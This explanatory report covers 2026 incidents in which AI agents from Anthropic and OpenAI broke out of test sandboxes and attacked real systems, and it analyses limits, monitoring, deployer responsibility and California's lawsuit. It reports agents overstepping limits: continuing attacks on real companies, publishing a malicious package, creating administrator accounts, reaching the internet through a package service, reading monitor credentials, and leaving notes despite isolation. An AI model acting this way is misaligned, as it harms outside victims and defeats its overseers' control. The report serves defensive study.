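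The false statement probably made things worse, because the models could take it as evidence that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and continued after recognising the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

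In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model usually kept attacking in the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

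Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now:

- confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed
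- have the model try to escape from it under close supervision
- check that the task can be solved
- monitor the run as it happens
- state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The test deliberately gave it internet access, so there was no network block to fail. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond what the test permits.

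### Stated, configured and tested limits

These cases show that a phrase like "the agent has no internet access" can refer to three kinds of limit. A stated limit is a sentence in a prompt, policy or contract. A configured limit is a setting that makes software refuse the action. A tested limit is one that somebody has tried to break, under known conditions and on a known date.

| Limit | How far the company had taken it | What went wrong |
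|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no internet access | Configured and tested | Agents overcame it |
| OpenAI: agents work alone | Intended | No effective barrier to leaving notes |
| OpenAI: monitoring of reasoning | Built, but not running on these tests | Missing |
| Anthropic: no internet access | Stated in the prompt | Misconfigured, so the connection was open |
| Anthropic: attack only the exercise's own systems | Not stated | Missing |

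The invoice agent may contact only the mail server, the ledger and the payment system. The firm could state this limit in the agent's instructions and configure it in the network allowlist. Each morning, a script inside the sandbox could test the limit by trying to reach an unlisted address. If the connection succeeded, the authorisation server could refuse the day's lease. This simple check would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection before any agent used it.

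It would not have revealed OpenAI's problem. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, so a test of that route would have passed. The agent then reached it through the package service. The invoice firm's tester should therefore also examine the three permitted services, since each may have connections that the agent lacks.

Test results also go out of date. OpenAI's technical report warns that gaps appear through human error or several small changes that seem unrelated, and it recommends continuous testing. A more capable model may also try attacks the tester did not.

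Testing the boundary is better than watching ordinary runs for failures, because failures are rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Reviewing a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. A firm would need some 70,000 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that its own rate was lower, assuming that failures occur at random. These six did not, since they happened in environments with an open connection, and four came from a single exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Checking each environment's connection is far easier than waiting for a rare failure to appear in a sample.

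### Would better configuration have been enough?

Isolating the environments as intended would probably have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, as the company itself believes. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandbox and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

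OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Some of the evidence points to ordinary mistakes, such as the monitors that were not running and the alert that did not stop the test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and harness used in the company's products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and repairing it did not keep the agents in. They got back onto the internet through a different flaw less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Similarly, under the US guidance of October 2026, developers should expect agents to find misconfigurations often.

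A capable agent with a task it cannot finish will probably find a gap eventually, so no company should rely on a single barrier to contain it. The damage then depends more on things the company can configure, including a second barrier, a monitor, and a rule that lets staff stop a run before they are sure something is wrong.

Monitors can fail too. Anthropic found that its live blocking software reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But it also found that newer monitors that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitor therefore needs to check what an agent does as well as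 what it writes, and the agent must not have access to the monitor's credentials or settings.

Better models would help, but not enough to replace the other measures. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

An easier precaution is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken or impossible task instead of looking for ways round it. The invoice agent's policy already does something similar. It sends an invoice to a person when the account or amount doesn't match, so the agent has less reason to look for another way to get the payment drafted.

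### Where a deployer's power ends

A company can repair its own sandbox but not the outside systems its agents have reached. Reid and colleagues devised their three settings for agents that deal with one another: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, and the open internet. The settings also fit the 2026 incidents, though the agents in those mostly dealt with other organisations' computers.

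OpenAI could act alone inside its own research systems. On 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 stores that agents had used for notes, and cut off network access. OpenAI needed an outside company only to fix the flaws in the package software.

Anthropic and Irregular were in the second setting. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, Irregular built the environment, and neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic can withhold models with reduced safeguards from partners that don't follow its new practices, but it still relies on the partner to seal the sandbox when a test is run.

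On the open internet, the companies could do little except stop their own agents and notify the victims. OpenAI could not cancel Hugging Face's credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them by the time OpenAI called. The public software library's own security system removed Mythos 5's package. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July could not act earlier because they had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

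Reid and colleagues look to shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action where a deployer cannot act alone, but they find that for some risks no existing body can act. Operators of widely used services can block or remove what an agent leaves there, and governments can require companies to notify victims quickly, but neither can reliably find an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

The invoice firm would move from the first setting to the second if its bank ran the payment system. The firm could still write "no releasing payments" in its specification, but the bank's software would have to enforce that limit. The firm should therefore get the bank's permission to test the limit with a forbidden request, rather than rely on the contract alone.

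### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

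The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, used a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

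OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but the complaint accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models hacked real systems during testing, which gives some support to the claim that the problem is widespread.

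The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that OpenAI began investigating after its own alert on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

It is common to remove safeguards when measuring a model's abilities, so a lot may depend on whether the sandbox and supervision were adequate substitutes. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the flaws were previously unknown and the combination of events was rare, but accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

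Blycha and colleagues argue that, under the law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about. On that view, OpenAI could have foreseen an escape without knowing which flaw the agents would use. But their argument relies mostly on Australian and English cases, and California's claims are not based on negligence, so a court may approach the question differently.

The difference between the limits OpenAI stated and those it configured is directly relevant to the claim that it misled the public. According to the complaint, the company gave assurances that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI says its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests, although other security tools were. A company that advertises a limit may therefore have to show that the limit was in force.

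Blycha and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary deployers. They argue that a deployer ought to know agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because companies have published incidents in which agents did so. A responsible director could not approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the firm revoke it. If the invoice agent caused a loss, the firm would be in a much better position with dated test results than with only a written specification.
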